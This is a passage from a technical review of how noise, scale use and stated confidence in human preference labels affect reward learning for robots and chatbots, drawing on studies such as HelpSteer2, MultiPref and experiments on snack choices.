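Slider answers predicted held-out answers significantly better than three-way choices did in both studies. Ratings of the learned trajectories didn't differ significantly between the two, though with random questions the trajectories learned from three-way choices were rated slightly higher. People found the slider no more expressive and harder to use, rating its ease at 3.8 against 4.5 for three-way choice in the first study and 3.6 against 4.6 in the second.

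Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory in this task, and that a harder task might reveal a difference. This explanation fits the simulations, where both methods came close to the best reward.

The log-likelihoods look less impressive when compared with uniform guessing. Treating all 21 slider positions as equally likely gives 10 × ln(1/21), or −30.4, if the reported logarithms are natural. The slider model with information gain beat that by 1.6 in the second study, with a standard error of 1.3. The model assumes so much noise that even a robot that knew the rewards exactly would average only about −27 when the true slider positions were well away from the ends, so there was little room to do better.

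The three-way model scored far below the benchmark. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's answers was about 1%, compared with 4.8% for blind guessing. A model that describes people correctly shouldn't do worse than blind guessing on average, so at least one of the three-way model's assumptions was probably wrong.

The large gap between the two methods in the user studies may owe more to a poor model of three-way answers than to the information in a slider. The likely problem is the "about equal" band. If the robot interpreted real three-way answers as it did in the simulations, it treated every choice of a side as a slider position of roughly 0.5 or beyond. Many people would presumably pick a side for a much weaker preference and keep "about equal" for trajectories they can hardly tell apart. The robot would then predict slider positions near the ends far too often.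 In the driving simulation, where people did follow the model, the two methods had almost the same log-likelihood at a σ of 0.3.

Wilde and colleagues considered a related objection, that the held-out questions favoured sliders because they were slider questions. They reanalysed the first study with three slider questions and three three-way questions held out, and sliders still did significantly better. A test on three-way answers alone would be more convincing, because half the answers in this one are slider answers, which would still penalise a robot that misplaces the handle.

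### One noise value for everyone

Wilde and colleagues set σ with a pilot study of three people, who each answered 20 random slider questions and 10 random three-way questions. For every value of σ from 0.05 to 1.00, in steps of 0.05, the researchers fitted a model to ten slider answers and the ten three-way answers, then checked how well it predicted the other ten slider answers. The best value was 0.35, and they used it for all 32 participants in the main studies.

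That is a lot of noise on a scale from −1 to 1. If the true position is 0.3, the recorded answer is on the wrong side of zero 16% of the time and exactly zero another 8% of the time.

Some of this may come from the model rather than from noise in people's judgments. The model treats as error the effects of any feature a person cares about that the robot doesn't measure, and any departure from a weighted sum. Each pilot model also used one σ for both kinds of question. If people pick a side even when their preference is slight, their three-way answers conflict with their slider answers, and a larger σ reduces the model's penalty for that conflict.

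Wilde and colleagues say the high σ suggests their model may be inaccurate, and they propose learning σ during the interaction or replacing the normal distribution. A σ shared by all participants also can't account for some being more careful than others, so the robot will give too much weight to some people's answers and too little to others'.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis that includes the slider work, uses separate noise parameters for demonstrations, choices and sliders. This at least allows for a person being more consistent with one kind of answer than another.

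*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* includes a small study in which seven people gave comparisons and demonstrations for five reward functions in a navigation task. The researchers estimated β from four of the functions and used it to infer the fifth. Fitting β this way improved learning from demonstrations, which people gave through awkward, slippery controls. It mattered less for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. An estimate of noise from one interface may therefore be badly wrong for another, even for the same person and task.

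### Ordered ratings of robot behaviour

Other robot studies ask people to rate one motion at a time. *ROIAL* (2020) combines such ratings with pairwise choices to learn how people want a walking exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the legs, to move. Because the wearer feels every bad gait, the method avoids gaits similar to those that received low ratings.

*ROIAL* typically predicted its subjects' ratings to within one category, which is easy when there are few categories. It also reports high noise in the ratings, which may depend on the wearer's experience and the order in which they tried the gaits. If a mediocre gait feels good after a terrible one, the rating reflects a shift in the wearer's cut-point between categories rather than random error. The paper calls for a study to measure the noise directly.

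*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) fits a separate model for each user and also combines the two kinds of answer, by turning ratings of single settings into extra comparisons. This requires no further walking. Its formula for three possible answers uses the same noise level and indifference threshold for direct comparisons and for those built from ratings.

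That is a strong assumption. If two ratings have independent errors of equal size, their difference has an error about 1.4 times as large as either rating's. A person who compares two settings directly may make a smaller error, or a larger one if they have forgotten how the first setting felt. Fitting a separate model to each user avoids mixing noise from different people, but shared parameters within each model still mix the noise in ratings with the noise in direct comparisons.

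Ratings have also been used to train simulated robots by reinforcement learning. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains on people's ratings of single trajectories, without comparisons. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats each rating as both a category and a number, and learns how much weight to give each. Those weights balance two training objectives and don't measure how noisy a rater is.

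*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lets each person choose how many rating categories to use, with a minimum of two. If a clip is worse than everything they have given the lowest rating, they can add a lower one, such as −1. This suits people who can't know in advance how bad the clips will get, but it means cut-points can differ between raters and drift during a session.

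The instructions also encourage people to skip clips they are unsure about. Skipping probably makes the remaining ratings more reliable, so estimates based on them would understate the noise across the full set of clips. But the instructions also state what counts as good. In a hopping task, a robot that falls at once should get the lowest rating, one that hops once a higher rating, and one that hops several times in a row the highest. A researcher could therefore measure a rater's errors by comparing each rating with the number of hops, without inferring what the rater wanted.

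## Do people give consistent strength reports?

A label of "much better" is useful for training only if the same person would give it again next week, or if other people mean roughly the same thing by it. Researchers can test this by comparing several people's labels for one pair (reproducibility), asking one person about the same pair twice (stability), or comparing the labels with another measure of quality (accuracy). *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses these three terms, which come from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. People can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, someone who always prefers the shorter wedding message will give stable answers even if everyone else disagrees.

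### Agreement between people

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators label each pair. They measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' grades for the same pair) / (average squared difference if grades were matched at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Differences are squared, so a three-grade disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-grade disagreement. The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. If the grades had a standard deviation of 2, random matching would give an average squared difference of 8, and a kappa of 0.489 would mean that two annotators typically differed by about two grades on a pair.

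Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. It reached 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average label rounded to zero. They conclude that removing outlying labels effectively improves agreement and that the resulting data are reliable.

Keeping only the labels that agree raises measured agreement, whatever the labels mean. Suppose three annotators ignore the responses and choose at random among the six grades on the form (−3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3). Their kappa is 0. If a developer keeps only the pairs where the three grades span at most two points, 28% of the pairs remain, and their kappa is 0.83. Wang and colleagues dropped only about 10% of their pairs at this step, and their kappa was already 0.489 before it, so their annotators clearly weren't answering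 at random. Their kappa of 0.843 after filtering isn't evidence of this, because random grades can reach nearly the same value when filtered this way.

Whether the filter removes a pair also depends on how many people labelled it. The form had no "equal" option, so at least three of any five labels favour the same response. Three labels on the same side differ by at most two points, so the filter never removes a pair with five labels. If the labels are −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3, the three most similar are 2, 3 and 3, and their average rounds to 3. The cleaned data then record the second response as "much better", although two of the five annotators said that the first was much better.

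Dropping the near-ties removes more disagreement about the winner. It also leaves the remaining grades more spread out, which increases the disagreement expected by chance and so raises kappa further.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students compare pairs of chatbot responses on a five-grade scale, with two students rating each of 720 pairs. Filtering out the 13% of pairs on which the two students were three or four grades apart raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72.

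The same students had rated each response on its own, from 1 to 5, at a different time. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's strength label with the difference between that student's two ratings. The weighted kappa was 0.54 on all pairs and 0.59 after they removed the ambiguous ones. Removing those pairs greatly increased agreement between students but only slightly improved the match between each student's labels and ratings.

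### Noise or different tastes

Low agreement can mean that each annotator is inconsistent, or that consistent annotators want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses and rated their preferred one slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268. For HelpSteer2, the study calculated each person's preference from the difference between their two helpfulness ratings, and kappa was 0.389.

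A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator thought the first response was significantly better and at least one thought the second was.

Zhang and colleagues then read a sample of these pairs and labeled each with one or more causes of disagreement. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and unclear prompts, and that treating it as simple noise is a mistake.

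The conclusion is plausible, but their classification describes how the responses differ and doesn't test whether annotators would make the same choice again. Two annotators may disagree about a long answer because one likes detail and the other likes brevity, or because neither cares much about length and each happened to notice something different that day.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares groups of annotators in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs about whether the first response won, the second won, or the two tied. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

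Some of those reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes. If everyone is equally likely to pick either response, two groups that each agree internally by chance will prefer opposite responses half the time. Splitting the four annotators into mixed pairs, with one expert and one crowdworker in each, would show how often this happens by chance. Jha doesn't report that comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise.

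### The same person, asked again

Asking the same person a question twice distinguishes noise from unusual but firm tastes, because someone with firm tastes will give the same answer both times. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* notes that this is slow and expensive, and that people may get careless or relax their standards as they tire. For comparisons, it proposes checking transitivity instead, which means checking whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This requires at least three responses to the same prompt, which HelpSteer2 almost never has.

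*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small repeat test of graded preferences. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. Each judged responses to their own questions, so differences between people don't affect the result.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
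| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People did not repeat their preference in about a third of cases, although in some of these they may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other option. The study therefore used only the "much better" pairs to train and test its main model.

The difference between the two grades is 15 points, with a standard error of about 11 even if all 75 answers were independent. Some of this difference would appear even if every pair were equally hard. For the two wedding drafts, with β at 2, a gap of 1 and a cut-point of 1.5 for "much better", a person who says "much better" will pick the same draft next time 86% of the time, compared with 76% for a person who says "slightly better". The drafts and the noise are the same in both cases. The percentages differ because only a large random error, which is rare, would make someone call the worse draft "much better",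 so "much better" answers more often favour the better draft, which the person will probably pick next time.

The test also counts only which response people preferred. No one appears to have measured whether people who compare the same chatbot responses twice would say "much better" both times or switch to "slightly better". Without that measurement, we can't tell how much a person's cut-points move between sessions.

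*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how such a test could work, though it studied judgments of similarity rather than preference. People rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. It reports that individuals' ratings were highly stable, but agreement between people was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa) of 0.373 for overall similarity. People can apparently use a five-point scale consistently but differently from one another, at least when judging similarity.

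The evidence on ratings from 0 to 100 is less encouraging. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used existing data from PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items, and called the ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. The ratings were inconsistent in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

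Exact repeats are better evidence of inconsistency than similar items, which can deserve different ratings. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone had rated an identical prompt and response twice, at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 57% of the 44 cases were non-attitudes, meaning answers from someone who has no real opinion, and that 32% were preferences people had made up on the spot. They chose these cases because the ratings differed, so the cases don't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

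PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and that excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency, not symmetric noise. Part of the pattern may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't give two ratings 15 points apart.

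Ratings of single items differ from strength labels because a person in a generous mood might add 20 points to every rating without changing any of their comparisons. Still, the examples with "Hello" and the reactor suggest that some graded answers carry little information, and that a plain average of labels won't reveal which ones.

### Do strength labels match ratings?

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the strength labels correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. For 93.4% of the strongest preferences, the ratings differed by three or four points on the five-point scale. For slight preferences, the most common difference was one point.

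The annotators rated the responses and then chose a strength label in the same task. Someone who has just rated one response 5 and the other 2 will probably choose a label that fits those ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev separated the two tasks and reshuffled the items, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the students' strength labels and their rating differences.

The separation can't account for the whole difference between 0.90 and 0.55. Wang and colleagues removed the most contested pairs and then correlated averages over several people, and averaging cancels much of each person's error. The students' figure is based on individual labels, so it is probably a better guide to how far to trust a single person's "much better", though students on a course may have taken less care than paid annotators.

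The comparisons added information beyond the ratings. When two responses in HelpSteer2-Preference had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Even a high correlation between two reports wouldn't show that either one measures the reward gap. A person who favors extreme answers may rate responses 1 or 5 and also call most differences "much better". The two reports would then agree partly because the same habit shaped both.

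### The same words with different cut-points

People can differ widely in scale use, meaning their habits in answering a rating question. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, one annotator gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items and another to 81%. Yet every annotator's ranking of the items correlated at 0.71 or higher with the group's. When the experts compared items in pairs instead, the share of pairs they called ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

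The ordered logit model represents such habits as personal cut-points. Suppose that Ana and Ben assign the same rewards and both have a β of 1. The form offers only "slightly better" and "much better". Ana says "much better" when she perceives a gap above 1, and Ben only when he perceives a gap above 4. They judge different pairs, each with a true gap of 2. Each picks the better response 88% of the time, but Ana says "much better" 78% of the time and Ben 12%.

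A developer who doesn't know about the cut-points assumes both people mean the same thing by these words. The table shows the reward gap that minimizes the average loss for each pair, given unlimited labels. The margin and weight are both 1 for "slightly better" and both 3 for "much better", and the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95 respectively.

| Loss | Gap learned from Ana | Gap learned from Ben |
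|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Scaled | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Soft labels | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The plain loss doesn't use the grades, and the model learns both gaps correctly. With margins, the model learns a 40% larger gap from Ana than from Ben for the same difference in quality. If the true gap in Ben's pair were 2.8, the model would learn 4.6, which is still less than it learns from Ana's pair, where the true gap is 2. A chatbot trained on these rewards would favor the smaller improvement in Ana's pair over the larger one in Ben's. The scaled loss distorts the gaps much less, but it gives Ana's pair about twice as much total weight in training as Ben's.

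If Ana and Ben both judged every pair, the distortion would be the same everywhere. In practice, a few people from a large pool judge each pair. When pairs are assigned at random, the errors partly average out over similar pairs and mostly add noise. They don't average out if, for example, people like Ana judge the medical questions and people like Ben judge the code.

Scale use can affect more elaborate models, such as the one in *Diverging Preferences*. To identify responses that divide people, Zhang and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response an average reward and a variance. The model uses the same cut-points, 0.5 and 1.5, for everyone. If Ana and Ben had the same opinion of a pair but graded it differently, the model could explain their grades only as a difference of opinion.

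### Shifting every label by one grade

In the label-shift test described earlier, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted up to 100% of their HelpSteer2 training labels by one grade, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed within four points of the 84.3% reached with the original labels. They explain that the learned cut-points absorb systematic bias, so the result doesn't necessarily show that cut-points hardly matter.

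The explanation works when the same change applies to everyone. If all annotators start saying "better" where they used to say "slightly better", the model can lower one cut-point and leave the rewards unchanged. But a model with one shared set of cut-points can't represent shifts that differ between annotators, so it can't fit both Ana and Ben. The experiment didn't include such shifts.

RewardBench also measures only which response gets the higher reward, and moving a label by one grade leaves most of that information intact. On a scale from −3 to 3, a label of 1 can become 0 or 2 but not −1, so the change can create or remove a tie but never reverse a preference. In the same study, replacing a quarter of the labels with random grades also left accuracy about the same as with undamaged data. Since that much damage barely changed accuracy, the test would be unlikely to detect differences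 in how people use words.

A more relevant version would assign the training pairs to imaginary annotators, shift the labels towards stronger grades for half of the annotators and towards weaker grades for the rest, and then check both the sizes and the signs of the learned gaps.

### Giving each annotator their own cut-points

To correct for scale use, a developer can give annotator i a personal inverse temperature βᵢ and personal cut-points cᵢₖ, while all annotators share one set of rewards:

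P(annotator i gives grade k or stronger) = σ(βᵢ × (gap − cᵢₖ))

Because the rewards are shared, choices determine each person's βᵢ relative to the others, and grades then determine that person's cut-points. The developer still has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the geometric mean of the βᵢ to 1.

Most annotators don't provide enough labels to be estimated separately. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) counts 41,844 annotations in MultiPref, but only 80 annotators had at least 50 labels in the earlier part of the data and at least 10 in the later part. With 50 labels, the share of comparisons that an annotator labels "significantly better" has a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

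Partial pooling improves estimates from small samples by moving each person's estimate towards the group average, especially when that person has given few labels. Suppose the logarithm of βᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. If one person's own estimate has a standard error of 0.5, that estimate and the group average get equal weight. With four times as many labels, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the person's own estimate gets 80% of the weight. The same method works for the cut-points.

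*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applies a related correction to clinicians' judgments of possible answers to questions about mental healthcare. It gives each annotator an offset and a slope in a Bradley-Terry model. The answer preferred by the question's author was always among the top three of the five options with this correction, but sometimes came last without it. This suggests that annotators' habits had distorted the uncorrected rankings, although the paper says that agreement with the question's author is not an ideal measure, and the author's preference is only one expert's opinion.

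*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the person is to give each label for each possible true preference. The matrix can represent someone who often says "tie" to avoid committing. The method reduces all labels to first, second or tie, which discards preference strength. A matrix for seven grades would need 42 separate probabilities per annotator, whereas symmetric cut-points and a βᵢ need four numbers. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it treats a person with unusual tastes as unreliable.

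The correction with personal cut-points has the same weakness, because it relies on shared rewards. An annotator who firmly prefers short answers will often disagree with the group, and the model will fit that disagreement with a low βᵢ. If Zhang and colleagues are right that most disagreement reflects taste, this mistake would be common.

Repeated pairs can show when a model has mistaken different tastes for noise. If an annotator looks noisy compared with the group but gives the same answer twice, the model should give that person different rewards on some features, such as length. The repeats should come after a delay, with the two responses in the opposite order and the earlier answer hidden. The developer should also record the grade on each repeat to see how far each person's cut-points drift. Thirty repeats give an estimate of one person's consistency with a standard error of about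 eight percentage points, so these estimates would need partial pooling as well.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat tests would still miss someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so answers a different question from the other annotators. They also argue that a richer noise model puts people with no opinion and people swayed by the wording on one scale, although researchers should drop the first group's answers and improve the question for the second.

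Letting the cut-points vary freely from prompt to prompt would also be a mistake. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the spaces between them can then absorb changes in a prompt's noise scale, so noise can no longer be told apart from how people use the rating scale.

A developer should test the correction on held-out choices, ignoring the grades. A model with personal cut-points will almost certainly predict grades better, because it accounts for the fact that Ana says "much better" and Ben doesn't. The probability that a person picks the first response depends only on βᵢ and the gap, so better predictions of held-out choices would have to come from better estimates of those. The developer could compare a model with shared β and cut-points, one with only personal cut-points, and one with both personal. If personal cut-points improved the predictions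 but a personal β didn't improve them further, that would suggest that these annotators are about equally noisy and differ mainly in how they use the words.

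## Does stated confidence predict noisy choices?

Strength labels measure noise only indirectly, so some researchers ask people how sure they are of each choice. If confidence rises with β, a person should reverse low-confidence choices more often than high-confidence ones when shown the same pair again. Low-confidence choices should also depend less steeply on the reward gap. Widening the gap from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of picking the better option from 73% to 88% when β is 2, but only from 56% to 62% when β is 0.5.

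People also tend to feel surer when the gap between the options is larger, and choices with larger gaps reverse less often whatever β is. A fair test therefore needs repeated choices and a measure of the gap that doesn't come from the choices or the confidence reports.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence reports can be useful even when the numbers are wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure makes the right choice about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the extent to which a person is right more often when they are more confident.

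Suppose Ana says she is 70% sure of half her choices and 95% sure of the rest, but is right only 60% and 80% of the time. Ben says he is 75% sure every time and is right 75% of the time. Although Ana is overconfident, her reports help a developer decide which of her choices to trust more. Ben's reports don't help with this, despite being perfectly calibrated, because he gives the same figure every time. A developer with a record of Ana's accuracy could replace her 70% and 95% with 60% and 80%. Without that correction, the developer would overestimate her consistency. On pairs with a gap of 1, her stated figures imply β values of 0.85 and 2.94, about twice the true values of 0.41 and 1.39.

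Correctness is harder to define in matters of taste. Researchers can check a choice against the person's next choice on the same pair, their ratings or bids for the two options, or other people's choices. These standards are also noisy. Someone who picks the better of two drafts 80% of the time will repeat their choice only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so a 68% repeat rate doesn't show that a stated confidence of 80% is too high.

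### Confidence in preference data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early RLHF project at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected a large number of confidence reports. Labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The reward model's training loss used only the choice. The researchers used the confidence reports to select reward models, by testing them on labels likely to be reliable.

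To find those labels, the researchers set a separate confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected the labeller to agree with them 80% of the time on average. This procedure makes sense only if agreement rises with confidence and the same point on the scale means different things for different labellers. But an average of 80% doesn't show the agreement rate at each confidence level, which could be 70% just above the threshold and 90% at the top. A labeller who happened to receive easier pairs would also reach 80% at a lower level of confidence.

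Agreement with a researcher is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because researchers make mistakes too. On one set of difficult comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they were all equally accurate and made independent errors, each would have been right about 84% of the time. A labeller who never made a mistake would then agree with a researcher on only about 84% of those pairs, and one who agreed on 80% would be right about 94% of the time.

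Stiennon and colleagues also tried training without the low-confidence labels. They found that these labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones did, but including them was still better than leaving them out. The Bradley-Terry model gives a reason to expect this. For an evenly matched pair, the information a choice provides about the reward gap is β²/4, so a choice made with half the β still provides a quarter as much information. Meta later did the opposite and dropped weak preferences from Llama 3's training data, though it had far more comparisons to spare.

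Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, found that annotators agreed more when they were all certain of their choices. Six annotators compared 150 pairs of transcripts in which an AI agent served a customer. Three of them judged each pair on friendliness, clarity or whether the agent solved the problem, and each marked their choice as a guess, leaning or certain. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109.

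The paper also reports how often each pair of annotators on the same panel agreed. In total, pairs agreed in 78% of cases when both annotators were certain (137 of 176) and 61% otherwise (167 of 274). If annotators are equally accurate within each of these two groups of cases and err independently, their accuracy was about 87% when both were certain and 73% otherwise. These accuracies correspond to log odds of 1.9 and 1.0, so β × gap was roughly twice as large when both annotators were certain.

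The figures don't show whether β or the gap was responsible. If an agent is rude throughout one transcript and warm throughout the other, everyone will be certain and choose the same one, even if they are as noisy as before. Chang and colleagues had some control over the gap, because they created each pair by instructing the agents to behave well, acceptably or badly. Comparing agreement at each confidence level among pairs with the same two instructions would partly solve the problem.

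Other projects collect more votes. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked at least three experts to compare each pair of research reports and took the majority's choice. A majority vote gives a guess the same weight as a firm judgment. Two hesitant experts who are each right 60% of the time would outvote a confident one who is right 87% of the time, although the confident expert is more likely to be correct.

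### Choosing snacks twice

Psychologists have run a test much closer to the ideal one. De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence in value-based choice*, asked 20 people who had fasted for four hours to choose between snacks. Each person saw 170 pairs twice, with the snacks' positions on the screen swapped the second time, and after every choice rated on a slider how confident they were that the choice was right for them. Later they bid up to £3 for each snack in an auction designed so that honest bids were in their interest. The difference between the bids for the two snacks in a pair served as a measure of the reward gap.

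Choices depended more steeply on the difference in bids when people were confident. Letting the slope vary with confidence significantly improved the predictions for 19 of the 20 participants. The size of the difference in bids explained only 17.7% of the variation in confidence on average, so confidence wasn't just another measure of that difference.

People reversed 14.7% of their choices when they made them a second time. On a scale from 0 to 500, their average initial confidence was 211 for the choices they later reversed and 340 for those they repeated. Confidence still predicted reversals after the researchers controlled for the difference in bids.

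These results establish discrimination, at least for snacks, but the control for the gap is imperfect. People bid only once for each snack, after making their choices, and a single bid is a noisy measure of value. If two pairs each have a bid difference of 50p, but the true gap is £1 in the first and 10p in the second, people will be more confident about the first pair and reverse their choice less often, even if β is the same for both. For 19 of the 20 participants, confidence in the two showings of a pair was correlated even after controlling for the difference in bids. Something about the pair itself was therefore affecting confidence, possibly the part of the gap that the bids missed.

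As noted earlier, sorting choices by confidence also partly sorts them by the random error on each occasion. De Martino and colleagues' own model illustrates this. In their model, the brain collects noisy evidence for each snack until one total reaches a threshold, and confidence is the winner's lead at that moment. In simulations, the slope was steeper for high-confidence choices, although the noise setting was the same for every choice.

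Counting reversals doesn't fully avoid this problem. Even at a constant β, "very sure" choices would reverse less often than hesitant ones, just as "much better" choices between the wedding drafts were more repeatable than "slightly better" ones.

Constant noise can explain why confident choices reverse less often than average, but only down to half the average rate. If a person picks the better option with probability p each time, independently, their average reversal rate is 2p(1 − p). At most, high confidence can show that the first choice was the better option, and the person will still reverse it with probability 1 − p. This is 1/(2p) times the average rate, which is never less than half of it. If people's surest choices on a pair reversed at a third of the average rate for that pair, their choice probability must have changed between occasions. This test requires reversal rates at each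 level of confidence, for pairs that the same person sees many times. A difference in average confidence between reversed and repeated choices isn't enough.

### Noise that people don't notice

People may also be inconsistent without feeling unsure. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021), 33 people rated how much they wanted to eat each of 64 foods, then rated them all again without having been told they would. The difference between the two ratings measured how much a person's valuation of a food varied. They then made as many as 240 choices between pairs of foods and rated their confidence in each choice.

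When the ratings of the two foods varied more, people chose the food with the higher average rating less often, but their confidence did not fall. Their confidence reports therefore did not reflect this source of inconsistent choices. The statistical comparison favoured, by a factor of 450, a model in which rating variability had no effect on confidence over one in which it did.

Some of this may come from how the researchers defined a consistent choice. If someone rates crisps at 40 and then at 80, the average of 60 is a poor guide to how much they want crisps when they choose. A choice that contradicts the average may still fit their appetite at that moment, so they have no reason to feel unsure about it. Reward learning has the same problem, because an annotator who prefers brevity in the morning and detail in the afternoon could be confident both times. Their choices would count as noise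 under a model with one fixed set of rewards.

Brus and colleagues then fitted a model that separates noise in valuing each food from noise in comparing the two values. Confidence was strongly related to the comparison noise but unrelated to the valuation noise. It was also higher when people weighted the two foods more equally, instead of favouring whichever one they were looking at. An annotator who reads one response carefully and skims the other might therefore report low confidence. But favouring the response they read carefully is a systematic error, and lowering β would treat it as random.

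Other studies suggest that confidence reports do sometimes reflect people's doubts about value. A model by Polania and co-authors (2019, *Nature Neuroscience*) explains the variability of value ratings and choices, and people's confidence in them. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* finds that people's confidence in their estimates of two options' values affects their confidence in choosing between them. That study relates one confidence report to another, whereas Brus and colleagues measured how much the ratings varied. People may carry a feeling of doubt from one question to the next without knowing how much their valuations vary. Someone who generally sounds sure would also report high confidence on both questions.

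In the snack study by De Martino and colleagues, people's confidence in their bids also predicted the accuracy of their choices much less well than their confidence in the choices themselves. This is a reason for anyone collecting preference data to ask how confident people are about each comparison, not just about each response.

Confidence can also rise when noise stays the same. Brus and colleagues found that people were more confident when both foods were appealing, although they chose no more consistently. In standardised units, the foods' combined value affected confidence more than five times as much as the difference between their values did. However, the study used only small differences, up to 20% of the rating scale, which limited how much the difference could matter. If annotators behave the same way, they will be surer when choosing between two excellent answers than between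 two poor ones. A developer who set β from their confidence would then overestimate their consistency on the excellent pairs.

### Certainty questions in surveys

Economists have long asked similar questions in surveys about things like flood protection, where respondents choose between options with different features and prices. Lundhede and colleagues (2009), in *Handling Respondent Uncertainty in Choice Experiments*, and Beck, Rose and Hensher (2013), in *Consistently Inconsistent*, let the noise in a choice depend on the respondent's stated certainty. A simple version is:

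β = exp(a + b × certainty)

The exponential keeps β positive. If b is 0.2 on a five-point certainty scale, β is 2.2 times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If b is 0, certainty carries no information about noise. Because b is estimated from the data, respondents don't need to be calibrated. But if people are more certain because the gap is larger, b will include part of the gap's effect.

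Dekker and colleagues' 2016 study of flood risk instead treats the certainty answer as an outcome, which the model must predict along with the choice. For reward learning, one version would be:

confidence = aᵢ + bᵢ × (distance of the perceived gap from zero) + reporting error

In this formula, aᵢ is how sure person i generally sounds, and bᵢ is how much their confidence changes with the perceived gap. A low report can then come from a small gap, an unlucky error or a cautious person, even if β is constant. If a model with a variable β still predicts new choices better, that is evidence that the noise varies.

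Brus and colleagues similarly modelled confidence in their food-choice data jointly with choices, response times and eye movements. They let two quantities vary from one choice to the next: the weight on the food a person wasn't looking at, and a multiplier on the evidence that plays a role like that of β. Confidence had a correlation of 0.87 with the multiplier, and letting both quantities vary predicted confidence better than holding them fixed. In an earlier dataset of 28 people from another team, the correlation was 0.70.

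That is the best evidence here that confidence tracks something like β, but it is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each choice happens only once, and the model estimates that choice's multiplier partly from the confidence report itself, so the multiplier and the report are not independent measurements.

Doubt can also push answers in a particular direction. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people to make decisions, such as how much to pay for a lottery, and to say how sure they were that each decision was close to what was best for them. People who were less sure gave answers closer to the middle of the range, so they tended to overvalue lotteries with a small chance of winning and undervalue those with a large one.

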